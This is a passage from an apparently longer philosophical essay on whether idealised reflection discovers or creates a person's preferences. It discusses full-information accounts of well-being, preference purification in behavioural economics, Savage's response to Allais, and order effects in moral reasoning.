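
### When the argument would change the goal

Daniel gives a lot of money away, and he thinks that one population is better than another if the people in it are happier on average. He knows this view has unpleasant consequences. If 100 people have 10 units of happiness each, adding one person in torment, at −10, would lower the average to about 9.8, while adding 100 people with decent lives, at 5, would lower it to 7.5. On Daniel's view, it would be better to add the person in torment.

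The obvious alternative is to care about total happiness, but that has an awkward consequence too. On that view, a huge population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a small population of very happy people. Daniel hopes somebody will find a view that avoids all such results. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems showing that nobody can, because no ranking of populations satisfies a short list of conditions that nearly everyone finds compelling. Daniel can't follow the proofs. Suppose that if he could, he would give up hoping for a better view and start caring about the total instead of the average. Does he already prefer the larger total, as Maya already prefers whatever wins the car?

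The explanation that worked for Maya doesn't work for Daniel. Her goal and the proof together leave only one answer, whereas Daniel would learn from the theorems that he can't keep all of his principles, but not which one to drop. Someone else could start with the same principles, follow every step of the proofs, and decide to accept the person's torment. If Daniel would decide otherwise, that is a fact about how he would respond to the proofs, and it is hard to find a goal he has today that this response would serve.

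Daniel could be said to have such a goal, to make the world better, and to have taken average happiness as a way of measuring it. Many people probably think of their principles like this. But the goal determines whether he should use the average or the total only if "better" has a meaning that supports one over the other. If Daniel means whatever he would call better after studying the theorems, then we have defined his present preference by the reflection that was supposed to reveal it. If he means something that is true whatever he thinks, and there is such a truth to find, he may be in much the same position as Maya.

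Some new desires are easier to place than Daniel's. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) describes someone who has never tasted pineapple and has no wish to, but would love it if he did. Tasting it would give him a new desire, but it seems that pineapple already suits him because he has the palate for it. Daniel may have a comparable disposition, perhaps a horror of suffering that is stronger than his attachment to averages. Several philosophers have tried to use such facts to say what is good for a person, by asking what she would want if she were better placed to judge.

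### Four accounts of the better-placed self

Sobel traces these accounts to John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges. Roughly, if someone fully acquainted with two things prefers one of them for its own sake, leaving morality aside, then that one is better for her. Most of the later accounts are also theories of a person's good. People care about more than their own good, so these accounts do not always identify what a person would prefer overall, but the same method could identify that too.

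Harsanyi's version is the most general. In his earlier work, he calls informed preferences "true preferences" and defines them as those a person would have with all the relevant facts, the most careful possible reasoning, and the state of mind most suited to rational choice. By this definition, Maya's true preference is to switch, since careful reasoning is what she lacks. The definition gives an answer for Daniel only if careful reasoning would lead him to one particular view.

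Richard Brandt (1979) tests a person's desires by a process he calls cognitive psychotherapy. The person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments, and finds out which desires survive. Nobody may praise or scold the person, or argue for a value, during this process. Suppose a man has avoided dogs since one bit him as a child. If he often pictures how dogs normally behave and his aversion fades, Brandt counts the aversion as irrational. If it survives, Brandt counts it as rational, however odd it looks.

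Brandt requires only information available at the time, which makes the process easier to imagine but ties the result to the state of science. A smoker in 1900 could have gone over everything then known about tobacco and still wanted his cigarettes as much as before. Don Loeb objected that a person's good shouldn't depend in this way on when he lives.

Peter Railton's account addresses a different difficulty. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) introduces it with the example of a labourer with little schooling. To be fully informed about the lives open to him, he would have to learn mathematics and discover the joy of proving difficult theorems. The informed man would then want to spend his evenings on mathematical problems, but we learn very little from this about how the actual labourer should spend his. So Railton asks what the informed man would want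 his actual self to want. The informed self becomes an adviser who knows everything about the actual person's situation and makes no errors of reasoning.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. An informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, even though the informed Lonnie isn't thirsty himself.

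A fully informed adviser would know where the car is, and in one game out of three would want Maya to keep her door. But she makes the same mistake in that game as in the other two, because she misjudges the chances. For the adviser's advice to reveal the mistake, the adviser must reason better than Maya but have only the facts she has. Full information and flawless reasoning are separate improvements, and they can lead to opposite advice.

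*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999) defines values as the things we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. To value something is to desire to desire it, so an addict may crave a drug without valuing it. The ideal condition is the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing. Sobel notes that people already do something like this. When we aren't sure whether something would be good for us, we try to picture it more fully, and we trust our reaction more when we have. This helps with ends much more than with means, since Maya could imagine driving the car in every detail and still be no closer to working out which door to choose.

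Lewis also claims that something must be a value if we are disposed to value it, and cannot be one if we are not. Svavarsdóttir (2020), in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value*, objects with the case of someone who cares about keeping her surroundings extremely clean but doubts that this is of great value. Lewis expected such objections, and replied that anyone who insists such a case is possible must explain in detail how it could come about. But the doubt is ordinary, and she doesn't seem confused. She could imagine her spotless kitchen perfectly, want to want it, and still wonder whether it matters.

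### Could one mind compare all its possible lives?

These accounts assume that somebody could be in the position they describe. Sobel (1994) argues in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the approach is unworkable when that position includes full knowledge of every life a person could lead.

Facts about income, health and friendships leave out much of what a life is like to live, and for some lives there may be no way to find out except by living them. Having the adviser live them one after another wouldn't always work, because some lives depend on not having lived the others. Sobel gives the example of an Amish person who knows nothing of the other ways of life around her. Someone who remembered ten years as a rock musician couldn't experience her life as she does, because the memory would change the experience.

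Alternatively, the adviser could forget each life before beginning the next, and recover all of the memories at the end. The adviser would then live each life as it should be lived, but would have to judge them all at once, from some particular outlook. The Amish woman may find the musician's life empty, while the musician may find hers suffocating. If the adviser shares only one of these outlooks, they won't judge the other life fairly. If the adviser has both, we need some further way to settle the disagreement.

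Connie Rosati made a similar objection in 1995. As Norlin (1995) explains in a review of her paper, someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness is choosing what sort of person to become, whereas someone choosing between licorice and peach ice cream keeps the same tastes whichever they eat. To appreciate both lives fully, the adviser would have to be so changeable that they would have no settled character from which to prefer one of them.

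Norlin replies that Rosati hasn't shown that such an adviser is impossible, only that one is very hard to imagine. That is fair, but defenders of these accounts use the adviser to explain what a person's good consists in, so they should give some idea of how the adviser would choose.

A better reply is that the adviser doesn't have to rank every pair of lives. If two of Maya's possible lives differ only in that she has chronic back pain in one of them, nobody needs to live both to know which she would prefer. Other pairs may have no ranking, just as some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald. The objection then applies to comparisons between very different lives, such as the musician's and the Amish woman's, but not to many everyday ones.

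Norlin also suggests limiting the adviser's information about a person's options to everything that person is capable of knowing, rather than everything there is to know. Rosati might accept such an account, since she writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free from emotional distress and aware of the information available to her. This limit avoids the worst of the problem, but it means giving up on saying what someone would want if she could know things that are beyond her.

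Rosati also objects that, even if the adviser is possible, a person may have no reason to care what the adviser wants for her. If a woman freely points out her friends' faults, her adviser has to feel for the friends to understand what this is like for them, but the woman may have no such feelings. Norlin compares her with someone who hates chocolate and hears that an imaginary version of him, obsessed with chocolate, would order the chocolate pie.

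Rosati assumes here that a thing can be good for someone only if she is capable of caring about it. Sarch (2010) examines five arguments she gives for this assumption and concludes that none succeeds. If Sarch is right, sympathy might be good for the tactless woman even though she could never care about it. But that wouldn't show that she *prefers* to be sympathetic. Something could be good for a person who will never want it, as vaccination is good for a baby, but a person's preferences have to be her own.

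A second reply does help. Rosati complains that the full-information account identifies a person with her current motives, and so can't properly handle someone whose personal ideals conflict with them. Beaulieu argues in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that her ideals can count as part of her motives. If the tactless woman sometimes wishes she noticed more of what her friends feel, she already has a reason to listen to the sympathetic adviser. If she has never wished this, the adviser's advice reflects someone else's preferences.

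### When becoming informed changes the answer

In 1978 the philosopher Robert Shope described a mistake he called the conditional fallacy. People make it when they define a fact by what would happen under a certain condition, even though meeting that condition would change the fact. It is like checking whether someone is asleep by asking her, which could wake her.

Suppose we define what is good for Maya as what she would want for herself if she understood everything relevant. Lessons in probability would help her a lot. But if she understood everything relevant, she would already understand probability and have no use for the lessons, so the definition wrongly implies that they aren't good for her. The same problem arises for anything whose value depends on a person's limits, such as a map, a reminder or a second opinion.

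Railton's adviser avoids this version of the mistake. An informed Maya doesn't want lessons, but she can want the actual Maya to take some.

However, becoming informed may also change how the adviser feels about the person she is advising. Sobel (1994) suggests that an idealised self might see the actual self's life much as we would see our own life after severe brain damage, and might even think the actual self better off dead. People sometimes feel this way about lives that others enjoy living. If an informed Maya felt that way, her wishes would be a poor guide to what the actual Maya wants.

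Shemmer gives the example of John, who wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often. We can infer from this what would suit John, but not what is good for the neighbour. Similarly, if an informed self wanted leisure for herself and hard work for her actual self, we should suspect that she wants her actual self to suffer, rather than conclude that hard work is good for her actual self.

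Requiring the adviser to be benevolent, the obvious remedy, would make the account circular, because being benevolent towards someone means wanting what is good for her, which the account was supposed to explain. We could instead require the adviser to want what the actual person would enjoy, which would exclude, say, fine wine that she has no palate for. Shemmer points out that this also relies on an idea of well-being before the account has supplied one.

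Without such help, the adviser's new commitments can influence the advice. Shemmer imagines an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion. The information allows the conversion but doesn't require it, and an unconverted self with the same information would have made no mistake. The converted adviser wants the actual person to convert too. Shemmer argues that the adviser can't justifiably want this if it would be unreasonable for the actual person to do it. Daniel is in a similar position, because the theorems allow him to choose total happiness but don't require it.

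A safer, narrower question for the adviser is what would best serve the person's current goals. Maya's adviser can answer it because Maya wants a car. But this only works when the person already has a goal that settles the matter, so Daniel's adviser would have little to say.

### Advice from a mind the size of a galaxy

Joe Carlsmith points out that no human brain could hold full information, although philosophers often write as if a person could acquire it by reading widely and thinking hard. He imagines a version of himself that could hold it, with a brain the size of a galaxy, and asks whether he would trust that version's advice.

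The enormous self shows Carlsmith the world it would like to create, which is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. The machines are computing something that the self can't explain to him. It tentatively compares this to happiness, and also compares it to abstract jazz. When he asks whether any of it is conscious, the closest short answer is no. Carlsmith could help create this world or instead create one full of happy puppies playing in the grass. The enormous self warns him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

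By assumption, he would agree if he went through whatever turned him into the enormous self. But he would also come to agree with many things if somebody rewired his brain, so his future agreement isn't enough to show that he prefers the mirrors now. He needs reason to think that the enormous self understands more deeply what he cares about, and hasn't just come to care about something else.

Even if Maya can't follow the proof, she could get a reason of this kind from a friend who can. The friend might tell her that the proof is sound, and she can judge whether the friend is honest and good at mathematics. Shemmer places a similar condition on the adviser. The actual person need not be able to understand the justification for the advice, but someone she could reasonably trust must be able to understand it, at least in principle. Otherwise, the advice becomes an imposition. Carlsmith has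 no such friend, because anyone able to understand the mirrors would be almost as strange to him as the enormous self.

The enormous self might build up a record by recommending twenty smaller changes over the years, each of which puzzled Carlsmith at first but which he later understood and was glad of. He would then have some evidence that it knows what he cares about, though much weaker evidence than Maya gets from her tally of 300 games. She can count cars without changing her mind about whether she wants one, whereas Carlsmith's gladness might itself be a result of the changes. And even if the enormous self was right about changes he eventually understood, it may not be right about one he never will.

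Carlsmith's comparison with a dog makes the authority of such a mind look still more doubtful. If we gave a dog full information, along with the brain to hold it, we would have something like a god that used to be a dog. An owner deciding whether to have a sick dog put down would look at whether the dog still eats, sleeps and enjoys going out, and wouldn't think this being's opinion settled what the dog wants. The comparison isn't exact, because people can reflect much better than dogs and often want to know more than they do. But the galaxy-sized mind may be at least as far from a person as a person is from a dog.

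He puts more trust in a much less impressive imaginary self. It can go anywhere, watch what his choices do to other people, and see how things would have gone if he had chosen differently, but it can't understand anything that he couldn't. If that self told him not to do something, he would be inclined to listen.

Advice about ends may also fail to give people what they were looking for, even if it saves them trouble, as an oracle's advice to switch would save Maya. Svavarsdóttir suggests that someone who asks whether her commitments are worthwhile may want to do the thinking and feeling herself, and may welcome an oracle no more than a reader starting a thriller would welcome being told who the killer is. Daniel might accept a mathematician's word that the theorems are correct, but he would be much less likely to accept anyone's word that he ought to care about total happiness.

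### Someone who never understands the explanation

One might try to avoid imaginary selves by explaining a choice to the person who made it and seeing whether she regrets it. Gilboa (2010), in *Questions in Decision Theory*, defines behaviour as rational for a person if she doesn't wish to change it when confronted with an analysis of it. New facts don't count, so someone who regrets a bet because she lost it may still have been rational, whereas someone who regrets it only after hearing a theoretical argument was not.

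Gilboa proposes the definition to help theorists decide what to do when people break the rules of decision theory. Theorists can either teach people the theory or change it to fit how people behave. Teaching makes sense if people want to change their choices once they understand the rule they broke. If they understand the rule and still don't want to change, their behaviour will persist and the theory needs to change instead.

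He also describes two people who make the choices that Allais defended. A decision theorist explains the independence axiom, which those choices violate. The first person understands it and wishes to change her choices, while the second doesn't understand the explanation at all. The theorist concludes that the first person behaved irrationally and the second rationally. Many readers would take this for an objection, but Gilboa accepts it because he doesn't treat rationality as a reward for intelligence, and because the second person will go on choosing as before.

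That may be a good reason for a theorist who wants to predict what people will do after a lecture, but it is no reason to think that the second person has reflected on her choices and endorsed them. By Gilboa's test, Maya is rational to keep her door as long as she can't follow the proof, and so was Erdős until the simulation persuaded him. The same doubt applies to experimental subjects who left a choice unchanged, since they may never have seen how it broke a complicated rule.

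Gilboa's test excludes new facts, which creates a further problem in Maya's case. The results of 300 games are facts, although she could have roughly predicted them from the presenter's rule if she had known how. On a strict reading of the test, her change of mind after seeing them wouldn't count. Yet she would be far more likely to learn from the results than from the proof that she was making a mistake by her own standards.

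We could count Maya's answer only if she has understood the explanation. A teacher might help by using a hundred doors. Maya picks one, and the presenter opens 98 others, all hiding goats, which leaves one other door closed. Most people can see that their first guess was probably wrong and that the presenter had to avoid opening the door with the car. But we can't treat her willingness to switch as proof that she has understood, because then everyone who understood would agree with us by definition. It would be fairer to ask her to predict how often each strategy would win if there were five doors and the presenter opened three, and to accept whatever she decides once she correctly answers that keeping wins one time in five and switching wins four. This fixes the test for people who can learn, but it gives no result for anyone else.

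Gilboa and several colleagues draw a distinction that offers another solution. They call a decision objectively rational if the case for it would persuade every reasonable person, and subjectively rational if nobody can persuade the person who made it that she was wrong. Maya's decision to keep her door may be subjectively rational, while switching is objectively rational for anyone who wants the car. We can then say that she would endorse switching if she understood the case for it, because other people with the same goal do so once they understand. We have no similar evidence in Daniel's case, since reasonable people who have studied the theorems for years still disagree about which principle to give up. Gilboa expects objective rationality to leave many choices open.

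### Three standards of reflection

On the least demanding standard, a person's reflective preference is whatever she would conclude after an hour of quiet thought with the knowledge and skill she already has. This preference is usually well defined, and the simplest way to find it is to give her the hour. But Maya would probably spend the hour convincing herself that the two closed doors are equally likely to win, and would keep her door. By this standard, she isn't acting against her reflective preference, and neither is Daniel when he gives his money to raise the average.

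If we ask instead what people would prefer after good teaching, Maya's behaviour differs from her reflective preference. Any competent teacher who succeeded with her would bring her to the same answer, and she would still want the car. Her preference is well defined even if no lesson ever succeeds, because her goal and the presenter's rule determine what she would have to conclude. Daniel's is well defined only if he would reach the same view whichever good teacher he had and whichever theorem he studied first, which he might. If one teacher would leave him caring about the total and another about the average, he has no single preference by this standard, though he may still have one on easier questions, such as whether it is good to relieve someone's pain.

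The most demanding standard appeals to reflection that nobody could teach the person to do. Even by this standard, some reflective preferences are as definite as Maya's. A chess player who wants to win prefers a move that wins against every reply, if there is one, even in a position so complicated that no one will ever find it. The retirement saver's preferences are only partly this definite. A perfect calculation would rule out many of her options, such as a fund that copies another and charges more. But the choice among the rest depends on how much comfort she would give up at forty to be safe at eighty, and she may never have had a view about that.

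If reflection would give someone new ends, and nobody she could trust would be able to follow that reflection, there is very little basis for claiming that she already has the resulting preference. Carlsmith, for example, currently wants the puppies, even though he may one day become something that wants a world of mirrors.

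## Does reflection discover preferences or create them?

In a 1990 experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students, who were given the mug and could then sell it back, asked for a median of $7.12. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that both groups faced the same choice, since every student would leave with either the mug or the money.

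Suppose a student, Priya, values a mug at $3 when choosing between it and money, but at $7 when selling it. She thinks about it for an evening and settles on $5. If the mug was worth $5 to her all along, both earlier valuations departed from her reflective preference. If she arrived at $5 only because she had to settle on something, there was no reflective preference for them to depart from. Someone's behaviour before reflection can diverge from her reflective preference only if there is already a fact about what that preference is.

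Priya preferred $5 all along only if she would have said it because of what she already cares about, rather than because of accidents of how the evening went. If she had rolled a die to decide, there might still be a fact about how it would have landed, but nobody would say she had preferred that number beforehand.

### Preferences waiting to be found

In 1996 the economist Charles Plott set out the view that people discover their preferences, which he called the discovered preference hypothesis. As Sugden (2024) describes it in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, each person has coherent preferences, but her decisions don't always reflect them, because biases affect her when a task is unfamiliar. On Plott's view, her choices come to reflect these stable preferences when she has enough at stake and enough practice.

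On Plott's view, psychology only has to explain departures from rational choice. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected with an analogy from eyesight. People overestimate distances in fog, which shows that they use blur as a cue to distance. Such cues also help them judge distances accurately, so accurate vision needs an explanation too. Likewise, anyone who thinks that practice makes people rational should explain how it does so.

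Sugden and several colleagues tested the hypothesis by having people make the same kinds of choice repeatedly, with real money and sometimes in markets. Participants often continued to violate expected utility theory. These results count against the hypothesis as a general claim, although a defender can always argue that the participants needed more practice.

Even if practice had made people consistent, they might not have discovered preferences they already had. Someone who takes a wine course may learn what she liked all along, or may learn to like what her teacher likes. One way to find out would be to send similar people to different teachers and see whether they end up with the same tastes.

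Many behavioural economists stopped assuming that people choose rationally but still assumed that they have rational preferences underneath. In their book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein want to make people better off "as judged by themselves". They count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this general approach preference purification. An economist starts from a person's choices, removes the effects of the person's mistakes, and treats the result as their real, or latent, preference.

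It is sometimes safe to assume what people would prefer on reflection. For example, energy companies sell identical electricity under tariffs so complicated that customers often fail to pick the cheapest, though they would rather pay less for the same thing.

Other cases are harder. In a 1998 field experiment, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to choose something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, than just after lunch. The time of day someone chooses doesn't seem like a reason to want a different snack next week, so something has apparently gone wrong. But the inconsistency alone doesn't show whether hungry workers overrate the Mars bar or workers who have just eaten underrate it.

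### The rational agent inside the shell

Infante and colleagues argue that preference purification depends on an implausible picture of people. Their main example is a cafeteria, also from Thaler and Sunstein, where customers tend to take whatever is most prominent on the counter. The argument has five steps:

1. A customer takes the cake if the cake is at the front and the fruit if the fruit is at the front. The purifier calls this a mistake, because the position of the food has nothing to do with the customer's interests.
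2. To say which choice is mistaken, the purifier needs a latent preference between cake and fruit that does not itself depend on their position.
3. This preference has to be the customer's own judgement. If the purifier just wanted to promote her objective good, there would be no point in asking what she would choose without her errors.
4. So no objective ranking guarantees that her latent preferences are coherent. Some process of reasoning available to her must make them coherent, and must give an answer for cake and fruit.
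5. Most purifiers never describe this reasoning, except to say that it lacks the flaws that psychologists have found in ordinary reasoning. Hausman does describe it, but he grants that sound reasoning may leave some pairs of options unranked.

The purifier therefore seems to imagine that each person has an "inner rational agent" whose thinking needs no explanation, and that ordinary psychology distorts this agent's information and interferes with its decisions.

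A purifier could reply that such reasoning may exist even if nobody has described it yet. Infante and colleagues try to show that it need not exist. They compare an ordinary customer, Joe, with an imaginary SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control, a supercomputer's memory and all published information. SuperReasoner knows how much he would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his health. He still has to decide how much the enjoyment matters compared with his health, and his extra abilities may not settle that. If they don't, he will feel the same pull as Joe towards whatever is at the front, and giving in to it will break no rule of reasoning.

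If a perfectly rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking of cake and fruit. He might choose arbitrarily, and there may be no way to find out which ranking he would choose. It would be very odd to say that Joe had that preference all along. I think this is the strongest part of the argument, because it describes how someone could remove every error and arrive at a definite preference without discovering one they already had.

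Some psychologists divide the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, deliberate one, and a purifier might identify the inner agent with the slow system. Infante and colleagues reply that the slow system evolved later, added to an automatic system that could already produce fairly successful behaviour. The slow system may have evolved to help with difficult problems rather than to make every decision by itself. This evolutionary account is speculative, but the purifier needs a positive reason to think that the slow system can rank everything.

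### Correcting choices without an inner agent

In February 2015, Sugden sent the paper to Kahneman, who disagreed with it. Kahneman wrote that people have preferences about the circumstances in which they choose. He thought most people would say that their "true self" is better expressed when they are calm and have time to think. If someone's answers conflict, we can ask which one she thinks represents her better, without assuming that she has a complete underlying ranking.

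Kahneman's example was a person on her way to the theatre who loses either her ticket or the same value in cash. Many people say they wouldn't replace the ticket but would still buy one after losing the cash, although the loss is the same. Kahneman had noticed informally that the order of the questions mattered. People who considered the lost ticket first often refused to buy another, then switched to buying when they considered the lost cash. People who considered the cash first said they would buy a ticket in both cases. He inferred that people see their answer about the cash as a better expression of what they want.

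In other conflicts, people might choose one programme against a disease when the results were described as lives saved, and a different one when the same results were described as deaths. When shown the conflict, they were "dumbfounded", in Kahneman's word, and didn't feel that either answer was more truly theirs. He accepted that the true self has no answer in such cases.

Sugden replied that when someone's true self does have an answer, Kahneman is attributing a latent preference to her after all. Kahneman seems to have accepted this, as long as latent preferences don't have to be rational in the classical sense. They still disagreed about how often people have a stable opinion about which choices represent them. Sugden suspects that this opinion also depends on the circumstances. A dieter may say at breakfast that her true self doesn't eat cake, but at a birthday party that her true self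 knows how to enjoy life.

Fumagalli (2025) replies differently in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. He abandons "ideal" preferences of the kind Harsanyi described and defends more modest "informed" ones, which a person can actually form using accurate information and careful judgement. These can be incomplete and even partly inconsistent. They count as informed because they meet certain standards of information and consistency, whatever psychological process produced them, so Fumagalli sees no need for an inner agent.

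He illustrates this with a method developed by the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. They count one option as better for someone than another only if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If her choice between them varies with how they are presented, they leave the two unranked, unless one of her choices is a demonstrable mistake. In Bernheim's later work, a choice is a mistake if she misunderstood her options in a way that conflicts with the information she had, and would have chosen differently had she understood them.

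The method implies that Priya prefers the mug to $2 and $8 to the mug, since she would act on those preferences whether she was choosing between the mug and money or selling the mug. Between $3 and $7, it doesn't determine which she prefers. Fumagalli regards such limits as useful, and they may be for a theory of welfare. But they don't support the claim that Priya makes a mistake by refusing to sell for $6.

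Fumagalli answers the charge about the inner agent by conceding much to those who think that people create their preferences. He cites Bernheim's view that people often don't combine the different aspects of an experience into an overall judgement until they have to choose. He also appeals to Nielsen and Rehbeck's finding that people willingly correct intransitive choices, but this support is weakened because the similar experiment in Bonn did not reproduce the result.

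### How Savage corrected himself

Savage's change of mind about Allais's lotteries looks like a clear case of discovery. He first preferred D, a 10% chance of the larger prize, to C, an 11% chance of the smaller one, but later called this an error. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, reconstruct how he came to reverse that preference.

The philosopher John Broome distinguishes requirements of rationality from reasoning. A requirement of rationality is a condition that a person's attitudes should jointly satisfy, such as that her preferences be transitive. Reasoning is a process that takes her from existing attitudes to a new one. She can know that her preferences ought to be consistent without having any way to make them so.

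In their reconstruction, Savage went through four stages:

1. He saw the lotteries as lists of prizes and chances, and immediately preferred D.
2. He then pictured them as draws from a hundred tickets, where C and D differ only on the first eleven. Assuming that one of those tickets came up, he asked himself whether he would swap a certain fortune for a ten-in-eleven chance of one five times as large, and found that he wouldn't. Assuming any other ticket, he was indifferent, since he would win nothing either way.
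3. He reasoned that C was better if one of the first eleven tickets came up, that C was just as good if not, and that one of those tickets might come up. He concluded that he preferred C.
4. He now had two opposite preferences, and he found that the one for D was no longer really a preference, although he still felt some attraction to it.

Only the third stage is reasoning in Broome's sense. It starts from Savage's own attitudes, so his conclusion wasn't arbitrary. But he found one of those attitudes by consulting his taste in the second stage, much as he had in the first. On Broome's account, reasoning can give someone a new attitude but can't remove an old one, so Savage's preference for D had to fade by itself.

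Dietrich and colleagues then ask what was wrong with preferring D. Savage had understood the prizes and chances. He hadn't made a mistake in his reasoning, because he hadn't reasoned, and he hadn't gone against his better judgement. If he had overlooked the comparison involving the tickets, that would explain why he had one immediate reaction and not the other, but not why the other should take priority. He came to regard C as the correct choice because he approved of looking at the lotteries as tickets.

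Savage's own illustration has the same gap. A man is buying a car for $2,134.56 and is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems trifling. Then he realises that if he already had the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio, and he concludes that he was about to make a mistake. He could equally have reasoned that if $93.85 is trifling to someone who can afford a car, perhaps he is too stingy when he shops for radios. Savage doesn't explain why the man should trust one comparison over the other.

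Someone who knew no decision theory might follow Savage through the first three stages and then find that her new preference for C faded, rather than her preference for D. Or she might drop her preference for D but find that it returned the next time she saw the lotteries as plain lists. Dietrich and colleagues conclude that Savage's story does not support the claim that economists can find people's latent preferences by removing their errors.

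I agree about people in general, but Savage may be an exception. His theory describes every choice by a table showing what each option yields in each possible state of the world, and he presented it at the same conference where he met Allais. He was probably already disposed to trust the tickets over the lists. If so, the choice he would endorse on reflection was settled before Allais questioned him, and he acted against that preference by choosing D. A passer-by who gave the same answers might have had no such preference to act against.

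### The same arguments in a different order

Leila is writing her will. She thinks half of her money should go to strangers in need and half to her relatives, but she isn't sure, so she decides to read two essays. One argues that a stranger's suffering matters as much as a nephew's, and concludes that strangers should get everything. The other argues that love and loyalty are most of what makes life worth living, and concludes that relatives should get everything.

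Suppose each essay moves her view halfway to its conclusion, but only if that conclusion is at most 60 percentage points away. If it is further away, she finds it absurd and decides that one of the essay's premises must be false. The table gives the share she thinks should go to strangers.

| Share at the start | After the strangers essay, then the family essay | After the family essay, then the strangers essay |
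| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 75%, then still 75% | 25%, then still 25% |
| 80% | 90%, then still 90% | still 80%, then 90% |

Starting from 50%, Leila ends up giving strangers three times as much if she reads the essay arguing for them first as she does if she reads it second. Rereading the essays would move the two results further apart, because each time she would accept the essay she already agreed with and reject the other. She doesn't lack information, since she has read both. She also hasn't obviously reasoned badly, since philosophers often reject a premise because it leads to a conclusion they can't believe.

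If the strangers essay happens to be on top of the pile, there may be a fact about what Leila would conclude, but that fact is mostly about the order of the essays. Before she reads anything, she has no reflective preference for either 75% or 25%. If she had started at 80%, the order wouldn't have mattered, and it would have been true beforehand that she would endorse 90% after reading both. In this example, the order matters only for people who start between 40% and 60%.

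If Leila had instead given equal weight to her original view and to each essay's conclusion, she would have ended at 50% in either order. So whether she has a definite reflective preference, and what it is, can depend on which way of reflecting counts.

### Choosing a way to reflect

Joe Carlsmith considers three ways to pick the procedure. He is discussing the view that what is valuable for someone depends on what she would value if she were idealised, but reflective preferences raise the same problem.

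One approach is to find a procedure that is best whatever the person's own attitudes are. Full information is the most promising candidate, because once Leila knows everything, she has no facts left to learn. But knowing more facts may not help her weigh an elegant principle against a strong conviction. In science, we can favour simple theories if simple theories tend to be true. On the view Carlsmith is examining, there is no independent truth about value we could use to check whether simplicity is a good guide there too. We could require Leila to be calm, or to imagine the strangers vividly, but then we need a reason to trust calm or vivid imagination that doesn't already assume something about what matters.

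We could instead respect Leila's judgment by using the procedure she trusts, but she may be as undecided about how to reflect as she is about her will. This approach also makes her views about reflection impossible to correct. If she learned that the procedure she trusted would lead her to stop caring about her nephew, she might reasonably decide that the procedure was flawed. Other people might trust procedures that would lock in their present beliefs before they had learned very much.

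The remaining option is to use the procedure that Leila would choose if she were idealised. But we can't know who the idealised Leila is until we have chosen a procedure for idealising her. Carlsmith compares this to choosing a voting system by a vote held under the best voting system. We could require only that people who go through a procedure would choose it again, but far too many procedures would qualify. Carlsmith imagines a novel that turns altruists into egoists without containing any falsehoods. Its readers would be glad they had read it, and so would the readers of a novel that turned egoists into altruists.

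Carlsmith thinks different procedures for reflection may give the same answers to many questions. He doubts, for example, that any plausible version of himself would want to spend its life eating bricks. Where the answers differ, he thinks a person eventually has to choose, and that by choosing she helps to create her values.

### Is there anything for reflection to get right?

If people partly create their preferences by reflecting, it is not obvious why careful reflection should have more authority than careless reflection. In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch raised a similar problem for theories on which something is good for a person because she would want it if she were idealised.

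Sobel summarises Enoch's main analogy. If someone wants to know the time, it makes sense to check that her watch has a good battery, because there is a correct time and a better watch is more likely to show it. If the time were whatever her watch showed, any reading would be correct and she would have no such reason to check the battery. Enoch argues that improving a person's desires likewise makes sense only if there is an independent truth for them to track. In that case, her desires at best indicate what is good for her, rather than making it good.

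Enoch grants that idealised desires give more plausible answers than actual ones, but he objects that using them looks like adjusting a theory until it gives the right results. Sobel doubts that this explains why philosophers have favoured idealisation. Nobody knows very much about what a fully informed person would desire, so someone who wanted a theory to give particular answers would be unlikely to base it on those desires.

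Sobel himself answers that a person can be right or wrong about what her options are like. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavours, vary the order, and make sure she is about equally hungry each time. They are trying to let her taste each flavour as it really is. They don't need a view about which one ought to win, and her liking still determines her favourite.

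A woman may desperately want to marry her high-school sweetheart without realising that they would make each other miserable. Sobel would say that, in a sense, she desires the marriage she falsely imagines rather than the one she would have. So a desire-based theory contains its own reason to favour informed desires, because they respond to what their objects are actually like.

Enoch also argues that if the aim is to connect what is good for a person with the person herself, her actual desires are the natural place to look. Sobel replies that people don't usually feel alienated from what they would want if they knew more. For example, visitors to a town ask local people where to eat, and don't worry that the resulting desires won't be their own.

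I think Sobel explains why information can improve a preference even if there is no independent truth about what to prefer. His answer works less well for Leila. She may know exactly what her money would do for her nephew and for the strangers, in which case neither 75% nor 25% is based on a false belief about the options. The ice-cream testers vary the order of the flavours because they assume the taster has a preference that doesn't depend on it. If her favourite was always whichever flavour she tasted first, they could report that, but they shouldn't pick one of the results and call it her real favourite.

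### Letting the actual self decide

The philosopher Horne accepts that one person may have many idealised selves who disagree. Horne's example is Greenie, who cares about the environment, her health, her relationships and interesting work. Starting from these desires, a well-informed and coherent version of her might want to be a marine biologist, an investment banker in green technology, or a violent eco-terrorist.

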